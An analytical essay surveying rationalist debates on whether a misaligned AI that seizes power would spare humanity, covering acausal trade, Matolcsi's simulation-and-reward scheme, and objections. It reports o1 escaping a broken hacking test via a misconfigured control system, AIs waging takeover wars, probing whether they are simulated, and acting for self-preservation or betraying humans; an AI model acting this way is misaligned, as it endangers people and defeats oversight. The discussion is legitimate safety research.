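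Christiano kept kindness and acausal trade separate, partly to avoid counting the same consideration twice. His example of trade was much like Nelson's 2007 promise: surviving humans simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won a conflict, and reward the kind ones. Matolcsi later worked out a similar proposal in detail. Christiano thought the AI would lose at most a billionth of a universe by sparing humans, and that humans would give up much more than that to survive.

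In his reply to Habryka, Greenblatt added that trade could save humans only if someone, not necessarily the AI, was kind enough to want them alive regardless of trade. If each civilization protected humans only because it expected the others to reward it, nobody would provide the reward. He compared overlooking this to designing a perpetual motion machine.

A comment on *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, apparently by Greenblatt, applies this distinction to Soares's 2022 argument. The commenter agrees that decision theory will not get humans a large fraction of the universe, but says Soares drifts into refuting the claim that it will, when the important question is whether humans could get a tiny fraction. According to the commenter, when Soares returns to that question, he almost admits that a tiny fraction is plausible but doesn't change his conclusion.

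The end of the post largely supports this. Soares allows that friendly aliens might have so much matter that they would build "great paperclip-piles" in exchange for a few spared species. He also says that aliens at the edge of our reachable universe might buy stored human minds from the AI. He insists that any such rescue would come from the aliens' compassion, not the AI's decision theory. That is a good answer to people who think LDT agents are friendly by nature, but it is a poor reason to expect no rescue, because a paperclip maximizer doesn't care why it is being offered paperclips.

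Soares's better objection was that the potential benefactors could use their resources for many other things. "Why us, rather than giant gold obelisks?" he asked. A reader of his 2023 post partly answered this by suggesting that if there are many alien civilizations, some may care about humans even if the average one does not. Neither Soares nor his critics can check how many such civilizations there are or how much they would offer to have humans spared.

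### Yudkowsky's $77

In September 2024 Yudkowsky took up a cruder hope. Some "e/accs", people who want AI development to go as fast as possible, had claimed that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) begins by working out what leaving Earth alone would cost an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep Earth lit, the AI would have to leave a hole in the shell. Earth has a radius R of about 6,400 km and lies at a distance d of about 150 million km from the Sun, so the share of sunlight it intercepts is

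πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and the same share of that is $77.18. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it.

The comparison overstates Earth's share of the AI's resources, because it treats the Sun as everything the AI has. Soares's 75 coin tosses imply about 4 × 10²² star systems within reach. As a share of all of them, Earth's sunlight is equivalent to about two billion-trillionths of a dollar for Arnault. Christiano estimates that sparing humanity would take a far larger share of the AI's resources, because he includes the losses from delay.

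Yudkowsky then considers whether humans could buy the sunlight. According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In his example, Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, they need 26 and 50 hours of labor. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45. But the principle assumes that both countries continue to exist whatever happens. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but people sent many of them to glue factories because their work no longer paid for their hay. To buy Earth's sunlight, humans would have to use it to produce more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they did.

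Thompson (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from an economic model of a self-interested superintelligence. In the model, the AI refrains from taking everything if humans can flee to a rival AI, or if it has a lasting stake in what they produce. Even without such a stake, it may hold back if humans can withhold their future output. In all of these cases, the AI spares humans for the work they do, without any acausal trade. This incentive lasts only while human work is worth more to the AI than whatever it could make from the same matter and energy, so the point about the horses still stands.

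Yudkowsky also had to explain why an AI would want the last of the sunlight. He argued that companies make money from AIs that solve hard problems, and that training them to do this makes them tenacious. His example was OpenAI's o1. In a 2024 hacking test, the program o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 found a misconfigured control system, started a new copy of the program and had it print the secret o1 was meant to steal. He added that if training gives an AI a hundred jumbled goals, a little more energy will probably always help with at least one of them.

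Christiano starts from the same mix of goals and concludes that one of them will probably involve slight kindness. The two conclusions are compatible, because an AI might have one goal that makes it want all the sunlight in the solar system and another that makes it leave some for Earth.

Yudkowsky's essay does not rule this out. He wrote afterward that Arnault could of course spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to", and that almost everything depends on that condition. The essay shows that s is greater than zero, which is enough to doom humans if the AI doesn't care about them and nobody offers it anything in return for sparing them. This successfully refutes people who relied on the size of the solar system alone. But if the AI cares a little or is offered something, the size of s matters a great deal, as it would matter to Arnault whether the cookie cost $77 or $77 billion.

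Readers debated this point in the comments on the essay. One noted that Arnault had given away tens of millions of dollars or more. Another thought he would gladly pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species. Someone replied that humans would be only one of many possible causes, and that if a late-generation AI gave humans a planet, all its other predecessors would want one too. Others thought humans had a special claim because they built the first AIs, or because they already exist.

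The best reply in Yudkowsky's favor was that an AI might care about humans a little, but not enough to keep them alive. Suppose an AI would pay $1 for a person's survival. If the economy around it is rapidly taking Earth apart, air, food and a safe place to live become expensive, and $1 will not buy them. This challenges Christiano's estimate of the price, which is the weakest part of the argument that slight kindness would be enough.

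Keeping humans alive could also take a smaller share than the $77 represents. Yudkowsky pointed out that a human body runs on 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output, would sustain everyone alive. He meant that an AI that cared about humans could save them even in a small solar system. By the same figures, an AI that cared very little could still spare the energy to keep them alive, though perhaps not on a sunlit Earth.

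### The "slightly nice" thread

Arnold started his thread on 24 September 2024 because he thought the dispute was unresolved and that Soares, Christiano and Yudkowsky were tired of arguing with each other. Several people who answered him wanted to discuss the AIs people are likely to build rather than all possible minds. Because these AIs learn from an enormous amount of human writing, one person predicted that an AI built on a language model would by default be about as kind as humans are, though further training could change this a lot in either direction. One person who replied doubted that the outputs reveal much, since a model can produce kind sentences without preferring kindness.

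This argument is stronger than Christiano's single observation of humanity because it identifies a way for human kindness to get into the AI. It does not show that the kindness would last as the AI grew more capable. Another person objected that human kindness varies too much to be reassuring. Human values have produced both Gandhi and Hitler, and millions of ordinary people followed each.

One commenter objected that people may spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, but they spend much more on eating them. An AI with a little kindness could similarly have a stronger desire that humans get in the way of. Christiano had partly anticipated this objection. He was disputing the claim that an indifferent AI would kill people for their atoms, and he agreed that an AI might want something incompatible with human survival, such as turning Earth into a giant data center.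 The comparison with farm animals fits that kind of AI, but it is a poor model for an AI with no particular use for humans.

Others worried that competition would select against kindness. If AIs build further AIs and fight over resources, those that use nothing on humans might leave more successors. One person replied that an AI that mainly cares about long-run power can do whatever it needs to compete and be kind later, so selection need not remove its kindness. The same person made an exception for a race so extreme that the AIs' industry boils the oceans. Humans would then need enormous shelters, and an AI willing to give them only a millionth of its resources might be unable to provide these.

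### Why they still expect violence

Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt thought a takeover would be safe just because sparing humanity would take so few of an AI's resources. Christiano thought a takeover was about as likely as not to kill billions of people, most likely through war between AIs. Expanding into space a few days sooner would make little difference to how much all the AIs eventually get, but it could decide which of them gets it. An AI fighting for most of the universe might therefore destroy Earth to save a few days, even if it would have given up a billionth of its resources to protect the planet in peacetime. A weaker AI might also kill people because it has no other reliable way to stop them from resisting, or to carry out threats meant to make them back down.

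The comment that appears to be Greenblatt's describes what could happen even if the AI spends a tiny fraction of its resources on humans. In this scenario, hundreds of millions of people die in the conflict, and the AI quickly rounds up most of the survivors and gives them a choice between being frozen and being killed. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt said he hoped nobody was waiting to learn whether an AI would kill literally everyone before worrying about alignment. He thinks a takeover would be obviously terrible either way.

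## Matolcsi: surviving humans could pay through simulations

Christiano had only sketched how surviving humans might compensate an AI for sparing people elsewhere. David Matolcsi turned the idea into a plan in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, posted in September 2024, the same month as Yudkowsky's essay. Under this plan, humans who survive in some worlds would give up planets so that humans in less lucky worlds can live. Matolcsi thought Soares had refuted several weak versions of the idea and left out the strongest one. The word "bamboozle" comes from a heading in Soares's 2022 post, and Matolcsi admits in a footnote that it gives the wrong impression, as the plan does not involve tricking the AI.

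### The plan

Suppose humans build an aligned superintelligence and settle much of the reachable universe. Matolcsi wants them to use a small part of it to simulate societies on the verge of building AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. In some of these simulations, a misaligned AI takes over. The simulation has to seem real to a "young" AI, one that is just smart enough to take over the world and has not yet built far more intelligent successors. If computers could not run a convincing simulation, humans could instead let life evolve on real planets under a sky of fake stars and watch it through tiny robots.

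Once the AI has won, the simulators watch what it does. To earn a reward, it must prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must then rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, stepping in only to stop them from wiping themselves out. It must make this commitment before it becomes smart or well informed enough to find out whether its world is real. It can otherwise take as long as it needs, because making the commitment permanent requires the AI to solve an alignment problem of its own.

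If the AI does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets, which it may use as it likes as long as it doesn't torture sentient beings. If it attacks the humans, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before binding itself, the simulators stop it and give it no planets, though they might give it a server to run on.

Like Nelson's promise, the plan is meant to influence an AI that takes over in base reality and cannot tell whether it is in a simulation. The AI could bind itself not to harm the people on Earth and still conquer the rest of the universe. As it expanded, it would grow more confident that its world was real, because simulating so much space would take a lot of computing power. By then, it could no longer harm the people on Earth.

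Matolcsi also listed rough rewards for any AI reading his post. He would subtract planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed during the takeover, but would still give it two if it permanently left some humans alive and free. He would also give it two if it killed everyone physically but kept conscious copies of their minds running in a virtual world. Improvements to Earth could earn it another ten, if the inhabitants didn't mind them and people of 2024 would largely have approved.

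Soares argues that humans cannot specify what they want precisely enough to bargain for it. Matolcsi replies that the AI only has to predict what its simulators would reward, and that it would have practiced this kind of prediction on its trainers. This seems adequate because Matolcsi is asking for much less than the best possible future, though the AI would never have encountered the simulators.

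### One planet against ten

Let q be the AI's credence that it is in one of these simulations, and suppose for now that it is otherwise in base reality. Suppose also that it values planets linearly, so that ten are worth exactly ten times as much as one. Sparing Earth costs it one planet if it is in base reality and gains it ten if it is in a simulation. It loses nothing by sparing a simulated Earth, because it could not have made real paperclips from it. The AI should therefore spare Earth when

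10q > 1 − q, or q > 1/11.

That is a credence of about 9%. For a reward of R planets, the threshold is 1/(R + 1), so an AI that expected only two planets would need a credence above one third. Matolcsi expects q to be well above 1/11, because one surviving civilization could run very many simulations. The ten-planet reward is a made-up figure, and he proposes that the survivors raise both the reward and the number of simulations if necessary.

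Nelson's 2007 promise worked poorly on a paperclip maximizer, which might not care about simulated paperclips. Matolcsi avoids that problem by having humans pay in real planets outside the simulation.

### Whether the AI could tell

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares's imaginary objector suggests training a young AI in games of increasing complexity, so that it is never sure when it has reached the real world. Soares answers that the AI would recognize reality by its computing power, which vastly exceeds that of any simulation humans could run. The AI could check this by solving problems that take enormous computation, such as factoring certain very large numbers. Reality would also be the first world with a convincing account of how the AI came to exist, and the first in which its hardware was made of the same stuff as everything else. Soares adds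 that a simulator would probably struggle to fake the stock market's reaction to a superintelligence's trades without simulating many human brains.

Matolcsi accepts this for simulations run by people with today's technology. His simulators would have the resources of many galaxies, enough to run the brains. The AI would not know how much computing power existed outside its world, or even whether the same laws of physics applied there, so factoring a large number would be weak evidence that its world was real. The simulators could also tamper with what the AI sees and, if necessary, what it thinks, although Matolcsi is unsure whether tampering with its thinking would be ethical.

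The plan also relies on the rule against testing. An AI in base reality has reason to check that its world is real before killing everyone. But if it is in a simulation, it loses the ten planets as soon as it begins the test. So if a q above 1/11 is enough to deter an attack, it is also enough to deter a test. Matolcsi counts building much smarter successors and starting large-scale space colonization as tests. However, the rule does not deter an AI that has already become convinced its world is real from what it noticed on the way to power.

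The simulators' ethics might also help an AI tell whether it is in a simulation. Matolcsi thinks they may create only beings who will end up glad to have existed. He would prefer the simulated humans to be unconscious or played by willing actors from outside the simulation. If the AI could detect this, the simulators would have to create conscious people and give them a good afterlife. They would also have to allow conscious AIs, because otherwise a conscious AI would know it was not in a simulation. But they would not create a permanently miserable AI. If people in base reality built one by accident, it could infer that it was not in a simulation and kill them all. Matolcsi considers such an AI unlikely and would rather accept the risk than give up the principle.

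A simulated AI does not have to be a copy of the real one. Matolcsi illustrates this with a universe containing only two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. God tells them that one of them is in base reality and the other is in a simulation run by aliens in a distant galaxy. Each can give up one planet. The one in the simulation will get ten real planets for doing so, and the other will get nothing. At even odds, giving up the planet gains each AI 4.5 planets on average, so Matolcsi expects both to do it. The aliens would then have saved a planet in base reality without simulating the AI that controlled it. Soares objected that the example depended on God's assurance, because real simulators would have to guess which AIs exist and would mostly guess wrong. He later withdrew this objection.

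Matolcsi apparently wrote in a later comment that deceiving a superintelligence is "actually pretty hard" unless the simulators intercept a great many of the AI's internal checks, and that without the deception their purchasing power would drop dramatically. He and Soares disagree partly about timing. Soares usually has a mature superintelligence in mind, while Matolcsi is talking about an AI that has only just taken over. His plan requires AIs to become smart enough to take over the world before they can see through the best simulation a civilization of many galaxies can build, and nobody knows whether they would.

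### Why simulators would want humans spared

Soares also argued that simulators who reward kindness to humans are only one possibility among many. Others might reward an AI for being very good at achieving its own goals, or for filling the universe with molecular corkscrews. He thought people imagined kind simulators because they wanted things to turn out well.

Matolcsi replied that the AI would consider who had a reason to simulate Earth at this moment. The obvious candidates are Earth's descendants, whether humans or AIs, and he thinks the humans have at least as much reason as the AIs. If so, the chance that the simulators are friendly to humans is at least as high as the chance that humans rather than the AI conquered the universe. He wrote his post mainly to give a future AI evidence that some people want to run these simulations. He did not rule out that the AI would think of so many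 other possible simulators that the friendly ones no longer stood out.

One commenter applied the argument to crows. If an AI should spare humans in case their descendants are simulating it, people should stop being mean to crows in case a "Corvid-god" is testing humanity. The same would apply to whales and elephants. The commenter suggested that the ancient relatives of crocodiles might have been much more likely than humans to produce a civilization with a friendly AI, and so might run far more of the simulations.

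Matolcsi answered that no crow fifty million years ago feared losing to the primates and wished for a way to reward merciful ones. Many people alive in 2024 feared AI, and some of them might live to run the simulations. This is a good reason to expect more simulators to care about humans than about crows. The plan then depends on survivors who remember being afraid, and whether they would still want to reward the AI is a separate dispute.

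### Paying from someone else's half

In another scheme Soares attacked, the AI gives humans half the reachable universe, and they use it to run many copies of the AI, so that the original will think it is probably a copy. The humans reward the copies that hand over half. Soares supposes that the reward is 1% of the universe. An AI that cooperates then ends up with 51%, the half it kept plus the reward. An AI that takes everything gets 100%, and the humans never run the copies. Even if the humans returned their entire half, the AI would only break even by cooperating.

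Matolcsi agrees that this scheme fails. In his plan, the payment comes from branches where humans solved alignment and the AI never controlled anything, so it adds to what the AI can get for itself. He also asks for one planet instead of half the universe.

Soares at first overlooked how little Matolcsi was asking for. He imagined that humans survive in one branch in a billion and simulate the AI a trillion times there, so that it thinks the odds are 1,000 to 1 that it is in a simulation. He argued that it would still get more paperclips by seizing the universe around it. After Greenblatt pointed out that the AI could spare one planet and seize the rest, Soares added a note withdrawing the criticism as it applied to that offer. At ten planets per simulation, the survivors in his example would give the AI ten trillion planets. Divided among a billion branches, that comes to 10,000 planets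 for each Earth spared. Soares still maintained that the number of simulations contributed nothing to the argument.

### Rewards and threats

His objector then raises the case of an AI that cares only about its own sensory experience and wants to keep its reward signal at 1. In the few branches where humans survive, they make a huge number of copies of this AI and give a reward of 0 to every copy that betrays them. The AI should then conclude that it is almost certainly one of the copies and should cooperate.

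Soares calls this a threat in the technical sense, because the humans are committing to harm the AI, and leave themselves worse off, unless it does what they want. He is fairly sure that an LDT agent would refuse, since an agent known to give in would attract threats from everyone else. Being stubborn wouldn't help the humans either, because they would have to carry out the threat even if they knew it had no effect, and their only reason for making it is that it might work.

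Matolcsi also rejects threats, mainly on moral grounds. He wants every simulated AI to benefit from having existed, even if it refuses his offer, partly so that the offer cannot count as a threat. This works for a paperclip maximizer, which can gain from the offer but cannot lose by it. If it refuses and attacks the humans, it gets as many real planets as it would have if nobody ran simulations.

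An AI that cares about its own experiences is a harder case, and Matolcsi proposes separate terms for AIs that mainly want to survive, protect their reward or finish some limited task. Such an AI loses little by giving up the universe, so he asks for much more. It should build a successor that shares human values, with a guarantee that the original AI will be protected, and hand over power. In a simulation, an AI that does this is certain to survive, one that only leaves the humans alone has a 50% chance, and one that attacks them has at most a 25% chance. To avoid encouraging takeovers, Matolcsi would reward an AI at least as well for deliberately letting its trainers align it.

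Without any simulations, an AI that has taken over might be nearly certain to survive. If almost all its copies are in simulations and it attacks, its average chance of survival falls to 25% or less. An AI that cares about the average over its copies would therefore prefer that nobody had made the simulated ones, which is why Soares calls the offer a threat to such an AI. Matolcsi can reply that these copies would otherwise never have existed and that each had some chance of a good life. This reply works better if the AI cares about the total over its copies instead of the average.

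Some commenters disliked the idea of fooling young superintelligences and expected older ones to retaliate. Matolcsi replied that he was offering deals that were good for the AI. But he came to agree that trying to get more than Earth would probably fail, because other simulators could make the same AI competing offers.

### Whether the number of simulations matters

Another commenter countered that an AI that wins could run its own simulations, in which young AIs take over and do as they please, to reassure its past self that it doesn't need to fear human simulators.

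Let p be humanity's chance of winning and s the number of simulations humans would run if they won. If p is small, the AI needs to run only about s × p/p′ simulations to keep its past self's credence that it is in a human-run simulation down to p′. For example, if p is one in a thousand and humans would run a million simulations, the AI can lower that credence to 1% with 100,000 of its own. The commenter added that these could be brief and crude.

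Sparing Earth is still the better choice for the AI, even though its one percent credence in being in a human-run simulation is well below 1/11. The 1/11 threshold assumed that an AI outside a human-run simulation must be in base reality, but the AI could also be in a counter-simulation, where it loses nothing by sparing a simulated Earth. The counter-simulations reduce its credence in base reality and its credence in a human-run simulation by the same factor, so the odds between the two are still about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the human-run simulation.

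Matolcsi replied to the commenter that running the simulations is not what takes most of the resources. To cancel the humans' offer, the AI would have to outbid them by rewarding its copies for attacking. He thought this would be hard because some people would give many distant planets to save Earth, while an AI that values planets linearly would not give up several to gain one. A paperclip maximizer could promise planets to its copies, but it was going to turn those planets into paperclips anyway, so the promise would give a copy a reason to attack only if the AI was prepared to waste the planets when the copy spared the humans.

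An AI that wants to survive might respond differently. Matolcsi worried that it would conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times and let every copy succeed forever. He did not know how to reason about this strategy. He still thought such an AI would leave Earth alone, because it would give up very little by doing so and would improve its chances of survival if humans were simulating it.

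The commenter who proposed the counter-simulations doubted that an arms race would happen at all. A paperclip maximizer with a good decision theory would simply act in whatever way led to the most paperclips across all the worlds it might be in. Let r be the measure of surviving branches divided by the measure of branches where the AI wins, and suppose the survivors run N simulations and pay R planets in each. A policy of sparing Earth gains the AI r × N × R planets for every planet it costs, so the AI should adopt it when

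r × N × R > 1.

The calculation with credences gives the same answer. If the AI counts real and simulated worlds by measure, its odds of being in a simulation are r × N to 1, and it spares Earth when R times those odds exceeds 1. Only the total payment, N × R, matters in both calculations. If r is one in a million, the AI has even odds of being in a simulation when there are a million that pay ten planets each, and is almost certain that it is in base reality when there is only one, which pays ten million planets. Either way, it gains ten planets on average for each Earth it spares. Matolcsi accepted this for an AI that maximizes expected value and follows updateless decision theory.

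The survivors cannot offer more in total than they have, which limits what they can get in return. The commenter compared the situation to a fight over a chocolate pie. If Alice would win with probability 1 − p, she and Bob might agree that he gets a slice roughly proportional to p. Bob does not get a bigger slice by promising to simulate Alice many times if he wins. The commenter saw no reason why humanity's slice should be enough to keep it alive for a billion years instead of a year or an hour.

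Greenblatt replied that a hundred-millionth of expected resources should be enough to keep humans from being killed. If p, humanity's chance of success, were one in a million, its proportional share would be a hundred times that. Matolcsi said that he had never wanted to enlarge humanity's share, only to trade away part of it. The bargaining argument therefore doesn't defeat his offer of one planet, but it does imply that simulations couldn't make up for a negligible chance of success. That chance depends on how many branches survive.

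### An AI that reasons less well

If only the total payment matters, the survivors could perhaps predict what AIs in other branches would do and pay accordingly, without simulating anyone. Matolcsi still wanted them to run many simulations, because he thought there was a decent chance that the first AI to take over would be less sophisticated than his critics imagined. It might follow something like causal decision theory, which he considered very common among humans, or not maximize expected value at all.

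A CDT agent ignores a payment that depends only on someone's prediction of its behavior, but not one that its behavior in a simulation might cause. An AI that dismisses small probabilities has no interest in a one-in-a-million chance of ten million planets but may care about an even chance of ten. Matolcsi argued that splitting the same payment among a million simulations would take few extra resources and would appeal to more kinds of AI. He also doubted that the survivors could make accurate predictions without running something like a simulation.

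One critic replied that the way people respond to threats shows they do not follow causal decision theory (CDT). Another commenter, who agreed with most of the post, thought that an AI moved by the number of simulations would be easy to exploit. Other civilizations could use the same method to take everything it had, and humans would then have to bargain with them instead. Matolcsi hoped that humans would be the first simulators the AI thought of, so that it would spare Earth before making any worse deals.

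Soares answered that the plan now relied on a convenient defect in the AI. If it works only on AIs that are silly in a particular way, the difficult part is getting exactly that kind of silliness into an AI and keeping it there. He saw no reason to think this would be easier than aligning the AI.

This would be a strong objection to a plan to build such an AI. Matolcsi only wanted a precaution in case one came about by accident, so he does not need to know how to produce the defect. But the precaution works only if the defect leads the AI to accept the offer, and an AI with poor judgment could just as easily misjudge the offer and turn it down.

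### Whether real systems would respond

Matolcsi imagined an AI that hears the whole argument and rejects it, because it sees a real planet in front of it and has no interest in rewards from simulators it has never met. He guessed that an AI with this attitude would not manage the complicated plot needed to take over the world, but he noted that some people are very shrewd in politics and deception and would still never take an argument about simulations seriously. In the comments, he called this one of the most serious objections to his plan.

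An AI that takes such arguments seriously is not necessarily safer. In November 2024, Matolcsi published *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, which begins with a story about an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that only makes predictions. Humans ask it whether their president will be happier in ten years if they go to war with a neighboring alien civilization or give in to its unjust demands. They would almost certainly win a war, so by any normal calculation they should fight. But the Oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation, run by someone who wants to influence Oracles in other universes. It calculates that most such simulators would have values closer to the aliens' than to the humans', and would show it a happy president only if it recommended surrender. It therefore predicts that the president will be happier if they surrender, and the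 humans give up their territory.

This is Matolcsi's plan with different simulators. An AI that would spare humans for a reward from outside its world might also betray them for one.

Matolcsi thinks the humans' main mistake was to ask the Oracle for a probability. They should have asked which choice had the higher expected value, because a decision usually matters far more in base reality than in a small simulation. For the same reason, he would turn down a $100 bet that he is about to see proof that he is in a simulation, even though he thinks he probably is in one while he is writing about simulations. The money would be worth little in a simulation that was about to end, but it could do much more good if his world is real.

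An AI that reasoned like this need not ignore the simulators and take Earth, because the ten planets are outside the simulation and are worth as much to it as ten planets would be if it were in base reality. The 1/11 calculation already uses expected values, which would rule out giving up half the universe for ten planets, but not giving up one planet.

The Solomonoff prior in the title comes from an idealized method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), set out Christiano's argument that many of these programs would contain agents with an incentive to tamper with the predictions. Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), gave the argument some credence but kept many reservations. No machine can carry out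 the method exactly, and a reader of Wyeth's post pointed out that the argument may or may not apply to the approximation a real robot would have to use. Matolcsi doubted that the argument would matter much in practice any time soon, because there are more ordinary reasons why a truthful Oracle is hard to build and dangerous to rely on.

The AIs that people train might turn out to be reward-seekers, which care about the reward signal itself. "Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?", a LessWrong post from February 2026, links to Matolcsi's proposal. His plan would work on a reward-seeker only if it cared about a reward from strangers, delivered after its world had ended, much as it cares about a high score from its trainers. An AI that wanted only the next score would not be swayed by an offer of ten planets. If it cared about reward that any copy of it might receive, anywhere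 and at any time, Matolcsi's offer could influence it, but so could an offer from anyone else able to simulate it.

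## Habryka: trade moves gains between worlds and should not change what we do or say

Oliver Habryka accepted that arguments like Matolcsi's could work, but he did not think they mattered much to decisions today. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he called acausal trade a potential multiplier on humanity's success. People who solve alignment can get more of what they want by using some of the resources they gain to influence worlds where others failed, but this depends on somebody solving alignment first.

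### A multiplier on success

Let a be the share of worlds, by measure, in which humans align their AI, V the value they get from each of those worlds, and m the factor by which trade increases it. The total is

a × V × m.

Trade can make m larger than one because survivors may care more about one Earth elsewhere than about ten more planets of their own. But whatever m is, the total grows with a and is zero if a is zero. Anyone who wants to increase the total should therefore work on making AI go well, as they would have done without hearing of acausal trade. Habryka added that they should want as much control over the future as possible, because that is what they would bargain with. He favored people thinking about these trades but had not made it a priority himself.

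One commenter replied that a multiplier on human success leaves out other species, because more competent aliens might save us even if civilizations like ours always fail. The commenter thought this was even worse to depend on. Habryka doubted it, but said he had not thought about it very hard.

Matolcsi agreed with most of this. He didn't consider the subject a top priority either, and he urged people to keep trying to prevent a takeover in the normal way. He also tentatively concluded that humans shouldn't behave differently if they are in a simulation themselves, which his own argument makes fairly likely. They might be especially kind to young AIs, in case the simulators are descended from them, but he thought people had obligations to AIs anyway. Still, he found it "a little suspicious" that the existence of godlike simulators should make no practical difference.

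Habryka also said that trade does not change the ranking of worlds. A world where humans align their AI is still better than one where they fail. This seems right, but many decisions depend on how much better one outcome is than another. Let L be the value a person places on the survival of everyone now alive, and F the value they place on the rest of humanity's future. Let t be the chance that a payment from elsewhere would save the people now alive after a takeover. If we ignore what the payment costs, the expected loss from a takeover is

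(1 − t) × L + F.

Raising t from zero to one half reduces the loss by about 0.05% for somebody who values the future a thousand times as much as the present population. It halves the loss for somebody who cares only about people now alive, because F is then zero. That person should be willing to give up only half as much to prevent a takeover, even though they still rank the outcomes in the same order.

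Greenblatt, who appears to have written many of the replies to Habryka, similarly concluded that these arguments should make people with common-sense moral views less worried about AI takeover. But he said that he himself, like Habryka, mostly cared about the long-term future.

### Saving people or replacing them

Habryka was not sure he would want to give an AI resources in exchange for sparing humans, even if he could. People in a surviving world could instead simulate Earth or rebuild it as a reserve, like the theme park in *Westworld*, and either seemed to him a lot easier. In Matolcsi's scenario, the survivors give up ten planets to save one. They could instead use them for ten new Earths, or for computers that might simulate far more. If the aim is to have as many good lives as possible, trading with the AI is at least ten times worse.

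Matolcsi conceded this in his post, calling the trade a bad deal for a total utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest possible sum of well-being. He described his own values as a kind of parliament, in which the utilitarian faction has no interest in the deal. He wanted to make it for the sake of the factions that don't want an AI to kill his friends and their children, who would gain nothing from ten new Earths.

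Habryka answered with a parody. Suppose he promises that if humanity aligns its AI, he will spend a hundred-millionth of his resources simulating early Earths where everybody survives. Nearly all experiences of living on Earth at this time would then belong to people who survive, so it would be "totally invalid" to claim that AI will kill everyone. He said anyone could win any argument this way. For example, someone annoyed by predictions that AI will improve suddenly could promise to simulate many Earths where it improved slowly.

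The parody would work against a plan to increase the number of survivors, but Matolcsi's proposed trade is supposed to change what the AI in base reality does. Simulating slow progress does not change how fast AI improves there. Habryka acknowledged part of this difference, saying that not dying in a base universe was more reasonable to care about than being right about the speed of progress.

Greenblatt replied that the scheme could save lives in the ordinary sense, even for someone who believes in and cares about only one physical universe. Nelson's 2007 puzzle shows how this could happen in a single world. The rogue AI spares the original inhabitants of Earth, so nobody has to decide whether a simulated person is the same as the one who died.

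Greenblatt did not think running simulations for this purpose would be acceptable by common-sense standards, but he thought bailing out aliens who would have done the same for us would not be strange by those standards.

Habryka allowed that this universe might survive because people like Matolcsi chose to trade away part of their share of the future to save it. He considered that "a kind of bad decision" but did not want to stop them. On this point, he and Matolcsi disagree mainly about whether saving particular people is worth more than creating a larger number of others, and less about what an AI would do.

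### Refuting the weaker argument

Matolcsi was also unhappy that *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* had become the best-known post on the subject. LessWrong had selected it for promotion in 2022, and Habryka had praised it and said he had sent many people the link. Matolcsi disliked the post's sneering tone, and he was baffled that it left out an argument Soares knew about. A commenter had asked Soares in 2022 about trade with branches where humans succeed, and Matolcsi read Soares's answer as a grudging admission that such trade might work.

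Greenblatt proposed two norms for such posts:

- Anyone who debunks a bad argument should explain the limits of the debunking, particularly if a stronger argument sounds similar.
- Nobody should imply that they have given strong evidence against a claim when they have only refuted some bad arguments for it.

He thought Soares's post broke both. He gave Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* and Yudkowsky's essay about sunlight as further examples of the problem.

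Habryka replied that debunking bad arguments is useful even when better ones exist. He thought it was more useful in this case than answering Matolcsi, because people were using the bad arguments to change what they did now, while Matolcsi's argument would not change anybody's actions. Matolcsi disputed this description of the post, saying that about half of it deals with hopes that are irrelevant to present decisions, such as friends elsewhere in the multiverse rescuing us, or future humans punishing simulated AIs that betray them.

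Greenblatt doubted that many people who worried about AI safety were working on decision-theory schemes to control an AI. He thought the main effect of Soares's post was to tell readers that decision theory should not make them feel better about their chances. If so, he thought, the post should have answered the strongest argument for feeling better. He compared Habryka's defense to saying that bad arguments against AI risk deserve more attention than good ones because they influence more people.

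Habryka then said he read Soares as arguing that game theory gives people who are pessimistic about alignment no reason to become more optimistic. On this reading, humans who win in some worlds can exchange part of what they control for something in other worlds, probably after giving some of the value to the AIs there, but they cannot increase their total share of the multiverse. Habryka agreed that the post would have been better with a section that said this explicitly. Matolcsi predicted that a poll would show most readers had instead concluded that if alignment fails, no clever use of decision theory or simulations will let them and their loved ones survive.

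Matolcsi's reading fits the post better. Soares answers an objector who wants only one star system, and a trade with another branch could secure that without increasing humanity's total share. Readers who wanted to know whether they might survive had good reason to think the post addressed their question.

Under Greenblatt's norms, Soares would have needed to add only a short note saying that humans in other branches might trade for our survival and explaining why he doubted they could. Habryka's point about priorities is a reason to keep the note short, but it does not justify omitting an objection that Soares had already discussed in his own comments.

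### What to tell parents

Matolcsi ended his post by asking people to stop saying that a misaligned AI would very probably kill literally everyone, or else explain why his argument was wrong. He was more critical of Soares and Yudkowsky, who warn people that AI will kill their children. Soares had also suggested that survivors might have better things to do with their resources than using them to help other branches. In that case, Matolcsi wrote, Soares and Yudkowsky should add to their warning that committing one-billionth of humanity's future resources would make the children much less likely to die, but that they would rather keep those resources in case they find a more enjoyable use for them.

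In the comments, he raised the figure to one hundred-millionth, about what he thought an AI might lose by delaying its expansion for a year. He told Habryka that anyone unwilling to spend that much should "forever lose the right" to appeal to people's sadness about the children. He had no objection if Habryka did not make that appeal, and said he respected utilitarians who were open about their priorities.

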